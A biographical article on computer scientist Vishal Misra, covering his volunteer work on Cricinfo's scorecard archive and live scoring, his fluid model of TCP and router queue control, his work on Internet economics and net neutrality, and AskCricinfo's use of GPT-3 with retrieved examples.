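# Vishal Misra's career, from Cricinfo and network research to AI at Columbia

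## Cricinfo and a doctoral thesis on Internet traffic, 1992–2000

Vishal Misra is a professor of computer science and electrical engineering at Columbia University and vice dean of computing and artificial intelligence at its engineering school. He helped build the cricket website Cricinfo as a graduate student, then became known among researchers for his mathematical models of Internet traffic. The field's two main professional societies elected him a fellow, the IEEE in 2016 and the ACM in 2018, according to Columbia Engineering's *Vishal Misra*.

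Misra earned a B.Tech. from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay in May 1992, then an M.S. in May 1996 and a Ph.D. in May 2000 from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, according to Columbia University's *Vishal Misra*. IIT Bombay's *Prof. Vishal Misra* lists all three degrees as electrical engineering. "My first computer science class was the one I taught here in Columbia," he said in Columbia University's *Finding Ways To Study Cricket*.

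### The scorecard archive

Cricket fans at American universities in the early 1990s had few ways to follow a match. Indian newspapers arrived a week late, so fans gathered on Internet Relay Chat (IRC), an early system of online chat rooms, and begged for scores. Simon King, a postdoctoral researcher in chemical engineering at the University of Minnesota, got tired of the begging. In March 1993 he adapted code by another user, Mandar Mirashi, into a program called CricInfo that ran in the #cricket chat room and sent the latest scorecard to anyone who asked. Neeran Karnik, a graduate student at the same university who soon added a menu-based interface, told this story in *CricInfo* (2008), and King added details in the comments below it.

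Misra found the chat room that autumn. Misra (2022) recalls in *Travis Basevi, my friend who changed the way cricket was consumed* that he had just moved to the United States when he joined "a ragtag bunch of cricket fans on the nascent internet", led by King. Much of what follows is based on Misra's recollections, which he published 17 to 27 years after the events.

The volunteers at first typed scorecards by hand from printed sources such as Wisden, cricket's annual reference book. Badri Seshadri, then a graduate student at Cornell, took on India's Test matches (the long form of the international game, played over several days), while another volunteer typed England's. Seshadri (2013) recalls in *A bot called Cricinfo* that everyone used their own format. Misra estimates that in the summer of 1995 the site still held only 5–10% of the scorecards for all Test matches and one-day internationals.

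Misra and Travis Basevi, an engineering student in Sydney, found that statistics packages for personal computers already contained the matches. They ran a package on one match at a time, captured the raw output, and fed it to Misra's program, which laid the match out in a new Cricinfo format, 80 characters wide. Misra had an internship near New York and went back to the office each evening after dinner, as Basevi was waking up in Sydney. Basevi compared the generated cards with Wisden and corrected them. To speed this up, Misra wrote scripts that totalled the figures for a whole series of matches. If the totals agreed with Wisden's, they did not check the individual cards. This method would have missed any errors that cancelled out, but it let two people get through thousands of cards in a summer.

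The archive was complete by the end of that summer and free for anyone to read. ESPNcricinfo, as the site is now called, also credits Basevi and Misra with finishing it in 1995, although its timeline mentions only the Test matches.

### Live scoring at the 1996 World Cup

For Cricinfo's live coverage at this time, a volunteer watched a match on television, edited a text file, and uploaded it about once every ten overs (an over is six balls). Perhaps one international match in five was covered this way. For the 1996 World Cup, though, the organising committee, PILCOM, had agreed to send Cricinfo its own live scorecards, and Misra had offered to convert them. The details that follow come from a first-person essay Misra wrote for ESPNcricinfo, which also appeared on Inc42 as *One night in 1996*.

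PILCOM sent no sample scorecards beforehand. On the opening day, the first card arrived after the twentieth over but covered play only up to the twelfth. One player appeared on it under three spellings ("Graeme Hick", "G.A.HICK" and "HICK"), and a catch could be recorded as "ct" or "CAUGHT". Misra concluded that no program could read such cards reliably. Meanwhile, the traffic burned out the network card of Cricinfo's server in Oregon. Seshadri remembers the site's machines using 96% of the bandwidth of the university department that housed them.

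For some days, volunteers around the world took shifts editing the scorecards by hand. One of them, in New Zealand, had to update three matches at once. Misra then turned to "dougie", a scoring program that Jacques de Villiers, a South African graduate student, had written about four years earlier. A scorer using dougie typed a short code for each ball, such as "." for no run or "2." for two runs, and the program updated the batsman's score, the team's total and the bowler's figures. Other people could follow the match only by compiling and running dougie themselves on a Unix machine, which very few could do.

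Misra had about ten hours before the next day's matches. His copy of the program crashed at once, so he spent the first hours repairing its networking. He then tested it on awkward cricketing cases and found, for example, that it could not record a batsman stumped off a wide ball. Late in the evening he asked Louis van Dompselaar, a programmer in the Netherlands, to write a function that would print dougie's output in Cricinfo's format, and it was ready when Misra woke up.

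Cricinfo's main web server was too busy with readers to do the scoring as well, so Misra divided the work between two copies of dougie:

1. A volunteer watching the match ran the "master" copy on a Unix machine elsewhere and typed in each ball.
2. The master sent each ball over the Internet to a "slave" copy on the web server.
3. The slave recalculated the scorecard after every ball and wrote it to a file.
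4. A set of scripts watched all such files, one for each match in progress. When a file changed, the scripts added the HTML that a browser needs and copied the result to the match's page.

Misra believes the system first ran on March 1, for Australia against Zimbabwe. He scored the final himself from Amherst, where the university's language centre had a large satellite dish.

The master and slave copies were already part of dougie. Karnik's blog post *The good ol' days* (2008) describes the program's "master" and "listener" modes as they worked in 1992–93. Seshadri explains that these let someone who was following take over as master if the scorer lost the connection. Misra put one of the listeners on the web server and turned its output into a page, so that readers needed only a browser. According to Seshadri, K.S. Rao, a professor at North Dakota State University and one of the leading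 volunteers, talked Misra into reworking the program, but Misra presents the idea as his own in his essay and does not mention Rao. Both men say Misra did the programming.

Some of the essay's larger claims are overstated. Misra wrote that Cricinfo had not missed live coverage of a single match between the main cricketing nations since that World Cup. But Seshadri dates the effort to cover every international match to 1998, and Misra himself wrote in 2022 only of "the large majority". The site's live coverage also began before that World Cup, since ESPNcricinfo's timeline includes live coverage of Australia's tour of Pakistan in the autumn of 1994. The claim that the system lasted about ten years is better supported, since ESPNcricinfo (2023) dates the hiring of a firm to replace dougie to 2005.

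### Leaving Cricinfo, and the title of co-founder

In the late 1990s investors funded Cricinfo, and it became a company with offices and employees. Misra had to choose between a full-time job there, which meant giving up the Ph.D., and a smaller role. He wanted an academic career, so he asked Basevi, who had by then moved to England and learned to program, to take over the live-scoring software. The two worked together once more, for the 1999 World Cup, on an interface that wrote each ball from dougie into a relational database. Earlier records had been plain text files. After that tournament Misra withdrew almost completely from Cricinfo.

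Basevi later built Statsguru, which Cricinfo launched in November 2000. Readers could use a web form to look up, for example, a batsman's record in the fourth innings of drawn Tests. Statsguru turned their choices into a database query and displayed the answer. Misra didn't know about it until it was announced. Basevi told him that it had grown out of their statistics scripts from the 1996 World Cup, but Misra estimated that the scripts made up "probably 0.001% of the project". He credits Basevi with designing the database, filling it from the old scorecards and writing the interface, essentially alone.

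Misra's employer, Columbia Engineering, calls him a co-founder of Cricinfo in *Vishal Misra Develops Revolutionary Search Tool for Data-Hungry ESPN Cricket Fans* (2021), and his old university, IIT Bombay, does the same on its award page. But Columbia's profile of Misra as a cricket researcher calls King the founder, and in his two essays Misra describes himself as a volunteer and a member of the site's management.

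People who were there, or who had reason to know, credit others with founding Cricinfo. Karnik's history does not mention Misra. King wrote under it that Cricinfo could never have existed without two people, one of them Mirashi. Seshadri calls King the "single leader" and says the two of them were the company's first two directors; ESPNcricinfo names both as founders. Podfriend's description of a podcast episode with King and Misra introduces King as the founder and Misra as "an early volunteer who was instrumental" in the database and live scoring.

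King's program had also been running for about half a year when Misra found the chat room. "Co-founder" is defensible only in a loose sense, for someone who built two of the parts that shaped what the site became. The evidence that he built them is good, and a fair amount of it comes from people other than Misra.

### How TCP sets its speed

While he maintained Cricinfo's software, Misra was working in Amherst on a more general question about overloaded networks. His thesis was about TCP, the Internet protocol that splits data into packets, resends lost ones and sets how fast a sender transmits. TCP has no direct measure of how much capacity is free along the route, so it has to estimate this by trial and error.

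It does so with a congestion window, the number of packets a sender may have in transit before it must wait for an acknowledgement from the receiver. A sender transmits roughly one window per round trip, so its speed is the window divided by the round-trip time. As long as every packet arrives, the window grows by one packet per round trip, from 20 to 21 to 22. When the sender detects a lost packet, it halves the window, say from 24 to 12, and then starts increasing it again, so a graph of the window over time looks like the teeth of a saw.

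Packets are lost mostly at routers, where they queue for a busy link. The simplest router drops packets only when its queue is full. By then delays are long, and many senders lose packets at once and slow down together. Active queue management (AQM) drops or marks some packets earlier, so that senders slow down before the queue fills. The best-known scheme when Misra was a student was Random Early Detection, or RED. A RED router keeps a running average of its queue length. When the average is below a lower threshold, the router drops nothing; between the lower threshold and an upper one, it drops packets at random, with a probability that rises linearly with the average; above the upper threshold, it drops every packet. Engineers had found RED hard to tune. In some conditions it did worse than the simple router, and nobody could say which settings would work everywhere.

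### The fluid model

Simulating every packet is slow on a large network. Misra, Wei-Bo Gong and Don Towsley, all at Amherst, instead treated traffic as a fluid, a smooth flow that differential equations can describe. Their first version, in 1999, modelled a single sender whose losses came at a rate independent of its own traffic. *Fluid-based Analysis of a Network of AQM Routers Supporting TCP Flows* (Misra, Gong and Towsley, 2000) made losses depend on traffic. In this model, senders fill the queue, the queue determines the losses, and the losses slow the senders. They presented the paper at the SIGCOMM networking conference in August 2000, three months after Misra's doctorate.

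The derivation starts from the two rules of TCP. Let W be the window, R the round-trip time, and L a counter that goes up by one whenever the sender detects a loss. Over a very short time dt,

dW = dt/R − (W/2)·dL

The first term adds one packet per round trip. The second takes away half the window at the moment of a loss, when dL = 1, and is zero otherwise. Losses come at random, so the next step is to average. If they arrive at a rate of λ per second, the average window follows

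dW/dt = 1/R − (W/2)·λ(t)

The remaining step is to find λ. A sender transmits W/R packets a second and the router marks a fraction p of them, which makes pW/R marks a second. Each mark reaches the sender about one round trip late, so the first equation below uses the values from time t − R. In the second equation, the queue grows at the rate packets arrive minus the rate they leave.

dW/dt = 1/R − [W(t)·W(t−R)/2R]·p(t−R)

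dq/dt = NW/R − C

The symbols are those of Hollot, Misra and colleagues (2002), in *Analysis and Design of Controllers for AQM Routers Supporting TCP Flows*, who use this simplified form, without TCP's timeouts:

- W is the average congestion window, in packets.
- q is the average queue length at the router, in packets.
- R is the round-trip time in seconds. It equals q/C plus the fixed travel time along the route.
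- p is the probability that the router marks or drops a packet.
- N is the number of TCP senders sharing the link.
- C is the link's capacity, in packets per second.
- t is time, and t − R is one round trip earlier.

Strictly, the R in the denominator under the product of windows is also the value from one round trip earlier, but the difference is small while the queue changes slowly. The second equation holds while the queue is not empty.

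Misra and colleagues acknowledge two approximations in this derivation. The averaging step treats window size and the arrival of losses as independent, although a sender with a larger window transmits more packets and so loses more. They also replace the average of a function with the function of the average, which they call "strictly not correct". Their defence is partly that, with many senders, the random part of the queueing delay becomes small relative to the regular part, and partly that the results were close to simulation.

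The equations are easiest to understand at equilibrium, where nothing changes. Setting dW/dt = 0 leaves 1/R = W²p/2R, and so W²p = 2. Setting dq/dt = 0 gives W = RC/N, which says that the senders together exactly fill the link. Hollot and colleagues work through a link of 15 megabits a second carrying 500-byte packets, which comes to C = 3,750 packets a second, with N = 60 senders and R = 0.246 seconds. Then

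W = 0.246 × 3,750 / 60 ≈ 15.4 packets

p = 2 / 15.4² ≈ 0.0085

(The paper gives these as 15 and 0.008.) The router has to mark about one packet in 118, which can be checked against the sawtooth. Each sender transmits 62.5 packets a second, so it receives a mark about every 1.9 seconds, or every 7.7 round trips. In that time its window grows by 7.7 packets, which is half of 15.4 and equals the amount the next halving removes.

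With 120 senders and the same queue length, each sender's window halves to 7.7 packets, and the router must mark packets about four times as often, at p ≈ 0.034. A fixed marking rate therefore cannot suit a link whose load changes.

### What the model showed about RED

To test the model, Misra and colleagues simulated a small network with two RED routers in a row and 200 TCP senders. Three quarters of the senders stopped after 75 seconds and resumed at 150 seconds. The queue lengths calculated from the model's equations followed those from ns, a standard packet-by-packet simulator, through both changes. They differed at the start because the model left out TCP's rapid increase in sending rate when a connection opens. The solver was 42 lines of code and took at most ten seconds per experiment, while some of the simulations took several minutes. The test compared the model with a more detailed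 one and used no measurements from a working network.

The equations also pointed to a fault in RED's running average. RED updates the average each time a packet arrives, moving it a small fraction α of the way towards the current queue length. The time between updates, δ, is then about 1/C on a busy link. Written as a differential equation, with x for the average, the rule becomes

dx/dt = K(q − x), where K = −ln(1 − α)/δ

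K measures how quickly old measurements lose weight in the average. With α = 0.0001 and 500-byte packets, a link of 5 megabits a second has K = 0.125 per second, which gives the average a memory of about eight seconds. At 15 megabits a second, packets arrive three times as fast, so K rises to 0.375 and the memory shrinks to under three seconds. With the same settings, the router now reacts to short bursts that the average was meant to smooth out. In the simulation at the higher speed, the queue swung up and down without settling.

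Misra and colleagues then made the packets three times larger, which returned the arrival rate to its old value, and the swings died away. This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because larger packets also return C, the capacity counted in packets, to its old value, and they concede that capacity itself affects stability. In a more direct test, they lengthened only δ and left the link unchanged. The queue became steadier as δ grew, but this result came from the equations, not the simulator.

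RED's oscillations persisted when Misra and colleagues removed the jump in its drop probability to 1 at the upper threshold, which had been proposed as another cause. They recommended a fixed sampling interval, independent of packet size and arrival rate, partly for security, since a malicious user could otherwise disrupt a router by sending very small or very large packets. They did not offer a setting that solved every problem. Cutting α to a tenth of its value steadied the queue but made the router slow to respond to changes in load.

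A group at Caltech, using its own model, also concluded in *Dynamics of TCP/RED and a Scalable Control* (Low, Paganini and colleagues, 2002) that TCP with RED becomes unstable as delay increases or, "more strikingly, when link capacity increases". Hollot and colleagues went further than the 2000 paper had. They judged that averaging the queue, which adds lag to a feedback loop already delayed by one round trip, had no benefit, so they designed a controller to replace RED.

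## Controlling and pricing Internet traffic at Columbia, 2001–2018

Misra joined Columbia as an assistant professor of computer science in 2001. He became an associate professor in 2005 and a full professor in 2016, according to Columbia University. He co-founded Infinio, which made storage software, and was its chief executive in 2011–12 and its chief technology officer from 2012 to 2014. His research in these years began with the queues he had modelled in his thesis and moved on to payments between networks for carrying each other's traffic.

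### A controller to replace RED

The replacement for RED appeared in April 2001, in a paper Misra and his three co-authors wrote while they were all still at Amherst. *On Designing Improved Controllers for AQM Routers Supporting TCP Flows* (Hollot, Misra and colleagues, 2001) begins with two faults of RED. One, already encountered in the 2000 paper, is that keeping the queue steady conflicts with responding quickly. The other is that RED sets its drop probability from the average queue length, so it can drop more packets only by letting the queue grow. When more senders share the link, users therefore suffer more delay as well as more loss.

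Their first design removed the averaging and made the drop probability proportional to the current queue length. In simulation, it settled much faster than RED. But it was stable only if the probability rose gently with the queue, which limited the probability to about 0.04 in a buffer of 800 packets. When they made the probability rise steeply enough to reach 1, the queue length swung widely.

The second design, the proportional-integral (PI) controller, avoids the ceiling by remembering its last drop probability and adjusting it. At each update the router computes

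p = p_old + a(q − q_ref) − b(q_old − q_ref)

where q is the queue length now, q_ref is the length the operator wants, and p_old and q_old are the values from the previous update. The constants a and b are positive, and a is the larger. Rearranging the terms makes the rule easier to read:

p − p_old = (a − b)(q − q_ref) + b(q − q_old)

The first term on the right raises the drop probability while the queue is above its target. The second raises it when the queue is growing and lowers it when the queue is shrinking. When the queue length is steady, the second term is zero, so the drop probability can stay constant only if the first term is also zero, which means that q = q_ref. The router can therefore hold the same queue length whether the load requires a low drop probability or a high one.

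PI also needs far less computation than RED. RED updates with every packet, or about 3,750 times a second on the 15-megabit link described earlier. Hollot and colleagues estimated that three to six updates a second would be enough for PI, but they used 160 in their simulations.

They set the target queue length at 200 packets and compared PI with a version of RED tuned for stability. With 60 long file transfers and 180 web sessions, PI settled faster. With 180 transfers and 360 web sessions, PI still held the queue near 200, while RED took a long time to settle and ended with a much longer queue. At 400 transfers, RED and the proportional design both filled the buffer, while PI became slower but still controlled the queue. These results all came from simulations run by the controller's own designers. Hollot and colleagues also noted that one version of a scheme by Athuraliya and Low, who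 had started from optimisation theory, was "very similar in flavor" to theirs.

### PIE and the cable modem

Memory became cheap in the following decade, and equipment makers put very large buffers into their products. TCP fills any available buffer, so these caused long delays, a problem engineers call bufferbloat. In *PIE*, a 2013 paper from Cisco, Pan, Natarajan and colleagues reported that test messages sent overnight from a hotel in Ireland to California often took eight or nine seconds. Most operators left RED switched off because it was hard to tune.

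Cisco's answer was PIE, short for Proportional Integral controller Enhanced. Its published specification is RFC 8033, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), by Pan, Natarajan and colleagues (2017), *Proportional Integral Controller Enhanced (PIE)*. At each update the router calculates

change in p = α(delay − target delay) + β(delay − previous delay)

This is the rearranged PI rule with queueing delay in place of queue length, α in place of a − b, and β in place of b. The defaults are α = 0.125 and β = 1.25 per second, a target of 15 milliseconds and an update every 15 milliseconds. Suppose the delay has risen from 20 to 25 milliseconds and p is 0.05. The rule gives

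0.125 × 0.010 + 1.25 × 0.005 = 0.0075

PIE halves the change when p is between 0.01 and 0.1, so p rises to 0.05375. If the delay had instead fallen from 30 to 25 milliseconds, the change before halving would be −0.005, and p would drop to 0.0475 even though the delay was still above target.

The switch to delay matters when a link changes speed, because the same queue takes longer to drain on a slower link. In one of Cisco's simulations, capacity fell from 100 to 20 megabits a second. Delay under RED stayed around 300 milliseconds until capacity came back, while PIE brought delay back to its 20-millisecond target in about three seconds.

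Another addition is automatic tuning, which includes the halving in the example. Constants small enough to keep the controller stable when few packets are being lost make it slow to respond under heavy congestion, so PIE changes p in smaller steps when p is low and larger steps when it is high. PIE also lets short bursts through without drops.

Pan and colleagues drew more on the fluid model than on the 2001 paper's use of PI control. The stability analysis in their 2013 paper starts from the equations of Misra, Gong and Towsley, and they state in the RFC that they used the same model of TCP to design α and β. They call PI control "classic" and cite a textbook for it; engineers had long used such controllers in other fields. They cite the 2001 paper, alongside a data-centre standard, as an earlier use of PI control on queue length.

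The last step, from PIE to cable modems, is well documented. In *QoE*, Pan, Natarajan and colleagues used a simulated modem to make the case for PIE to the cable industry. As they increased the number of TCP connections from 1 to 5 to 15, the average drop probability rose from 0.9% to 2.0% to 6.2%, while the delay kept returning to about 20 milliseconds. In October 2013 the industry's research body, CableLabs, published DOCSIS 3.1, a standard for sending Internet traffic over cable networks. It requires modems to include a variant of PIE.

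White and Pan (2017) explain in *Active Queue Management (AQM) Based on Proportional Integral Controller Enhanced (PIE)* that the requirement covers only traffic from the customer to the Internet. For traffic in the other direction, the operator's equipment must use some form of AQM, but the standard does not specify which. Operators can also switch the algorithm off. The cable version has a 10-millisecond target and calculates delay from the modem's own speed limits. White and Pan cite PIE but not Misra's papers.

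Columbia University claims that Misra's work "has found its way into" DOCSIS 3.1. This is accurate in the sense that Cisco's engineers built PIE on his model and on a controller he had helped adapt to routers. They did the rest themselves, including the switch to controlling delay and the tuning that made the scheme practical.

### Dividing the revenue

A packet usually crosses several companies' networks, and each company has contracts only with its neighbours. Two networks may carry each other's traffic as peers, or one may pay the other for onward delivery. *Internet Economics* (Ma, Chiu and colleagues, 2010), which Misra co-wrote with his Columbia colleague Dan Rubenstein and others, argued that these private deals make the whole Internet work worse. A network may hand traffic over at the nearest exit to save money, even if this makes the full route more expensive. It may also refuse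 a connection that would benefit everyone else.

They proposed that customers pay for end-to-end delivery, and that a common mechanism pool the payments and divide them among the networks by Shapley value. Under this rule from game theory, each member of a group receives its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the members could join.

In a simple example with no costs, one content provider, C, can reach the same customers, worth $100 in revenue, through either of two access providers, A and B. C earns nothing without an access provider, and A and B earn nothing without C. For each order in which the three could join, the whole $100 goes to the one whose arrival first makes the service possible.

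| Order of joining | Who completes the service |
|---|---|
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| A, B, C | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |

C completes the service in four of the six orders, so it gets 4/6 of the money, or $66.67. A and B each complete it in one order and get $16.67. Without B, A and C would split the $100 equally, so competition from B costs A two thirds of its income. A and C would each lose $16.67 if the other left, a balance that the proposal treats as fairness.

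Ma and colleagues proved that under this rule a network that chooses its routes to maximise its own share also maximises the total profit. Networks also gain from any connection they make that raises the total. In their simulations, every provider earned more than when networks used the nearest exit.

The practical obstacles are large. Somebody would have to collect the money and know what every possible group of networks could earn without the others. Thirty networks form more than a billion such groups, and the Internet has many thousands of networks. Providers would also have to give up control of their own prices, and Ma and colleagues conceded that the change was "likely controversial". Internet providers still settle their accounts through bilateral contracts.

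### The public option

Misra's next proposal needed only one new company in each market. It addressed net neutrality, the principle that an Internet provider should not favour some content or services over others. The US Federal Communications Commission had voted for neutrality rules in December 2010, and Verizon was challenging them in court. In *The Public Option*, Ma and Misra (2011) asked whether banning paid priority would make consumers better off.

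Their model includes consumers, Internet providers and content providers. An Internet provider divides its capacity into a premium class, for which content providers pay c per unit of traffic, and an ordinary class, which is free to them. Each content provider joins the class that earns it more. A neutral Internet provider has no premium class.

Ma and Misra measure consumer surplus, the benefit consumers get from the service, as

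Φ = Σ φ·α·d(θ)·θ

The sum runs over all content providers, and the result is an amount per consumer.

- φ is the value to consumers of one unit of the content provider's traffic.
- α is the share of consumers who use that content provider at all.
- θ is the speed each user gets.
- d(θ) is the fraction of those users who still want the service at that speed.

Congestion can reduce this surplus by more than the loss of speed alone would. Suppose half of all consumers use a video-calling service that runs at 2 megabits a second on an uncongested link. The service contributes φ × 0.5 × 1 × 2 = φ to the surplus. The paper's demand formula implies that a 10% slowdown drives away about 43% of the users of a service this sensitive to speed. The contribution then falls to φ × 0.5 × 0.57 × 1.8, or about 0.52φ.

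A monopolist earns the most from content providers by putting all its capacity into the premium class. Whether this hurts consumers depends on how much capacity it has. Ma and Misra simulated 1,000 content providers whose revenue per unit of traffic ranged evenly from 0 to 1, and who together needed about 250 units of capacity per consumer. With 200 units available, the monopolist earned the most by charging about 0.45.

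In a rough example, a monopolist's link has 200 units of capacity, and at a charge of c, the content providers that can afford to pay need about 250 × (1 − c) units. The link stays full up to a charge of 0.2, which brings in 0.2 × 200 = 40. At a charge of 0.45, only about 138 units are in use, but revenue rises to about 62. The monopolist earns about 55% more by leaving nearly a third of its network idle, and consumers lose the content that would have used it. Neutrality rules help here, but Ma and Misra allow an exception where capacity is extremely scarce and the content providers that can pay the most are also the ones consumers value most.

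They found that a neutral competitor, which they called a Public Option, would help consumers more. In their argument, consumers move between the two companies until both offer the same surplus. When the commercial provider attracts more customers, fewer people share the Public Option's fixed capacity, so those who remain are better off. Because the surplus is the same at both companies, the commercial provider's customers are better off too. The commercial provider therefore maximizes its market share by choosing the policy that gives consumers the most surplus. Neutrality is one of the policies it can choose, so consumers do at least as well as they would if the law required it.

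When several commercial providers compete for customers, the same reasoning applies to each, apart from a small gap that arises because content providers can switch abruptly between classes. In this case, Ma and Misra reversed their ranking. Having no rule was best for consumers, a Public Option came second, and compulsory neutrality was worst. They still wanted providers to disclose their capacity and charges.

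The argument depends mainly on two assumptions, that consumers are free to switch and that providers care about market share above all. Ma and Misra admit that neither holds fully, and that a real provider would weigh customers against what it could charge content providers. Even a tiny Public Option would be enough in theory, but they suggest that in practice it needs capacity in proportion to the share of customers that the monopolist cannot tolerate losing, such as 10%.

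Opponents of regulation would accept the result for competition but dispute the need for anything more. The economist Gregory Sidak, whose work Ma and Misra cite, argued in 2006 that charging different prices is essential to consumer welfare. Internet providers added that neutrality rules would weaken their reasons to invest. The model only partly supports them, because in it competing providers gain customers by adding capacity, but a monopolist has a reason to neglect its free class.

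Supporters of neutrality rules have a stronger reply: the model leaves out new companies, their main concern. They argue that an open network lets companies start without anyone's permission, but the model has a fixed list of content providers, so it does not account for services that never launch. It also leaves out the subscription fees that consumers pay and the cost of building the Public Option. Ma and Misra's model shows that such a company would keep its customers, but their claim that it could be profitable is based largely on a separate study of neutral providers.

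### India and Free Basics

India's dispute was about zero-rating, which lets customers use certain websites without paying for data and which the model does not cover. In February 2015 Facebook and the mobile operator Reliance Communications launched Internet.org, later renamed Free Basics, which zero-rated a few dozen websites for Reliance customers. In April another operator, Airtel, announced a plan under which app makers would pay for their users' data. Campaigners organised under the name SaveTheInternet, and people sent more than a million emails to the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI).

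Misra proposed that net neutrality should mean an Internet provider gives no competitive advantage to particular apps or services, through either pricing or quality of service. Many earlier definitions required networks to treat all packets alike. Free Basics could meet that requirement, because an operator can deliver every packet at the same speed and still charge for only some of them. Under Misra's definition, an operator may give every customer some free data to use anywhere, but it may not make one video service free and charge for its rivals.

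Facebook defended Free Basics with newspaper advertisements and prompted its Indian users to send TRAI a ready-made message of support. TRAI complained that these messages did not answer the questions it had asked. On 8 February 2016 the regulator banned operators from charging different prices for data based on content, with an exception for emergencies, and Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India within days. The second set of rules came in July 2018, when the government approved TRAI's recommendations that operators should not block or slow particular content or give it preferential speed. Those rules allow reasonable traffic management and specialised services.

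The two sets of rules match the two halves of Misra's definition, pricing and quality of service. There is less evidence that he influenced them. Campaigners in India took up his definition, so it could have reached the regulator through them. But Columbia University, which has an interest in promoting his work, says only that the Indian and Canadian rules "are in line with" it. TRAI could have reached the same position without him, since Chile and the Netherlands had already acted against zero-rating. It is reasonable to credit Misra with a clear definition that the winning side used, but not with the rules themselves.

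His support for a ban does not necessarily conflict with the 2011 paper, even though India had many competing mobile operators and the paper found no need for rules in a competitive market. The paper's model covers what content providers pay for priority. It assumes that consumers pay nothing for data, so it cannot be used to predict what happens when only some data is free.

Supporters of zero-rating argue that a limited service is better than none for people who cannot afford data. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in December 2015 that half of those who first went online through Free Basics were paying for the full Internet within 30 days. If so, the service was bringing customers to the open Internet, including to Facebook's rivals. But the figure came from Facebook, and it does not show how many of these people would have bought data anyway. Critics replied that Facebook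 set the technical conditions for joining and so controlled which services the poorest users could reach. They also said that operators could instead offer a small free data allowance for any website.

Seven months after the ban, a new operator, Reliance Jio, entered the market with free data for every site, and prices across India collapsed. Many millions of people came online without zero-rating, which weakened the argument that poor users needed a service like Free Basics. But this growth depended on a very rich investor's decision to build a new network, which nobody could have counted on when TRAI ruled.

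## From a cricket search engine to research on language models, 2020–2025

By 2020 Statsguru had been available for almost twenty years, but few cricket fans used it. Misra remembers its web form having about 20 drop-down menus, 15 checkboxes and 18 text fields. Over drinks in New York in January 2020, he urged Sambit Bal, ESPNcricinfo's editor-in-chief, to do something about the form, and Bal jokingly told him to do it himself. Misra tells the story in *What's Missing Between LLMs and AGI* (2026), an episode of The a16z Show, a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

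In *Introducing AskCricinfo*, Bal (2021) starts the story later, with a tweet in which Misra suggested that someone use a new AI tool to build an interface for Statsguru. Bal replied, "I am waiting for you to do it," and a few days later Misra sent him a prototype. The tool was GPT-3, which came out several months after the drinks, so both accounts can be true.

### What GPT-3 could do

GPT-3 was a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It wrote by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. OpenAI, which built the model, described it in a paper in late May 2020. Private access was still new when Chen and Chokshi (2020) discussed GPT-3 at the end of July in *16 Minutes on the News #37*.

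GPT-3 could also learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it, with no change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. Misra saw on Twitter that GPT-3 could translate an English question into SQL, a standard language for querying databases. But the model had no connection to Cricinfo's data and could handle only about 2,000 tokens at a time. Misra told Columbia Engineering that, after some experiments, he realised GPT-3 could solve only 5% of the problem on its own.

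### How AskCricinfo answered a question

Misra invented a compact format for cricket queries, which GPT-3 could not have seen in training. He then put together about 1,500 English questions with their translations into this format. Dalal and Misra (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, give some of these translations. With Misra's and Bal's descriptions, they show how the system would handle a question such as "highest losing team total in the IPL" (the Indian Premier League):

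1. The system replaces names with general labels, so "IPL" becomes "Tournament0".
2. It searches the solved examples for the questions closest in meaning. One of them is "biggest Tournament0 total in defeat".
3. It puts the closest few in the prompt, each with its translation, and adds the new question at the end.
4. GPT-3 continues the pattern by writing a translation of the new question: type = team, group by = innings, order by = runs, result = loss, tournament = Tournament0.
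5. The system puts the real names back, sends the query to Statsguru, the ball-by-ball database or the records pages, and displays the answer.

The search in step 2 matters a great deal. In a later experiment with llama-3, another LLM, Dalal and Misra replaced the example about defeat with an irrelevant one about sixes. The model then wrote "toss = lost" instead of "result = loss", confusing a lost match with a lost coin toss. It also copied a reversed sort order from an example about the lowest total. Its query would have found the lowest score by a team that had lost the toss.

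Misra applied for a patent in September 2020 and says he had the system working by October. He and two of his former PhD students, Abhinav Kamra and Hanhua Feng, set up a company called Ask Here First to turn it into a product. ESPNcricinfo launched AskCricinfo on 15 September 2021.

At first AskCricinfo fully covered only Twenty20, the shortest main international format. It could find who had taken the most wickets late in an innings, but not who the best or fastest bowler was. Bal advised users to ask for "Ben Stokes' bowling record" rather than "Ben Stokes' record". He admitted that his team had stopped trying for perfection. Misra said in 2021 that his additions had pushed GPT-3's 5% "closer to 100%", but he gave no test results. Five years later, in cricexec's *AI has arrived in cricket. The San Francisco Unicorns built the proof*, he called AskCricinfo "great for its time, but very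 basic".

### The claim to have been first with RAG

On the podcast, Misra said his system was the first known implementation of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), "at least to me." The programmer Simon Willison defines RAG as finding material relevant to a user's request and adding it to an LLM's prompt. AskCricinfo did this, so it counts as RAG.

Patrick Lewis and colleagues, many of them at Facebook, had described an earlier working system in May 2020, in the paper that named the method. Their system fetched passages from Wikipedia and used them to generate answers. Misra began only once he had access to GPT-3, and by his own account his system worked that October.

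Lewis and colleagues trained the search component and the text generator together, and their system retrieved passages containing facts. Misra could not alter GPT-3, and his system retrieved examples of how to translate a question, while the facts stayed in the database. He has a reasonable claim to an early commercial use of retrieval with GPT-3, and the date of the patent application supports it.

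### A table of every possible prompt

Misra did not understand why his system worked, and he found no explanation in the main papers on how LLMs are built. But OpenAI's interface displayed the probability of each possible next token, so he could watch the probabilities change as he added examples. At the first example, the tokens of his query format had very low probabilities because GPT-3 was predicting more English. The probabilities rose with each further example and were close to 100% by the time he asked the new question.

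Siddhartha Dalal, a statistician at Columbia, helped him develop an explanation, which they published in February 2024. It starts with an imaginary table that has a row for every possible prompt and a column for every token that could come next. Each cell holds the probability of that token after that prompt. In the row for "protein", the words "synthesis" and "shake" have high probabilities and almost everything else is near zero. Words about exercise are more likely in the row for "protein shake", and words about biology in the row for "protein synthesis".

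With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 8,000 tokens, the table would have 50,000^8,000 rows, a number about 37,600 digits long. Most of these rows would be for gibberish prompts, but the rest would still be far too many to store. Dalal and Misra therefore describe an LLM as a compressed approximation of the table, learned from the small part that its training text covers.

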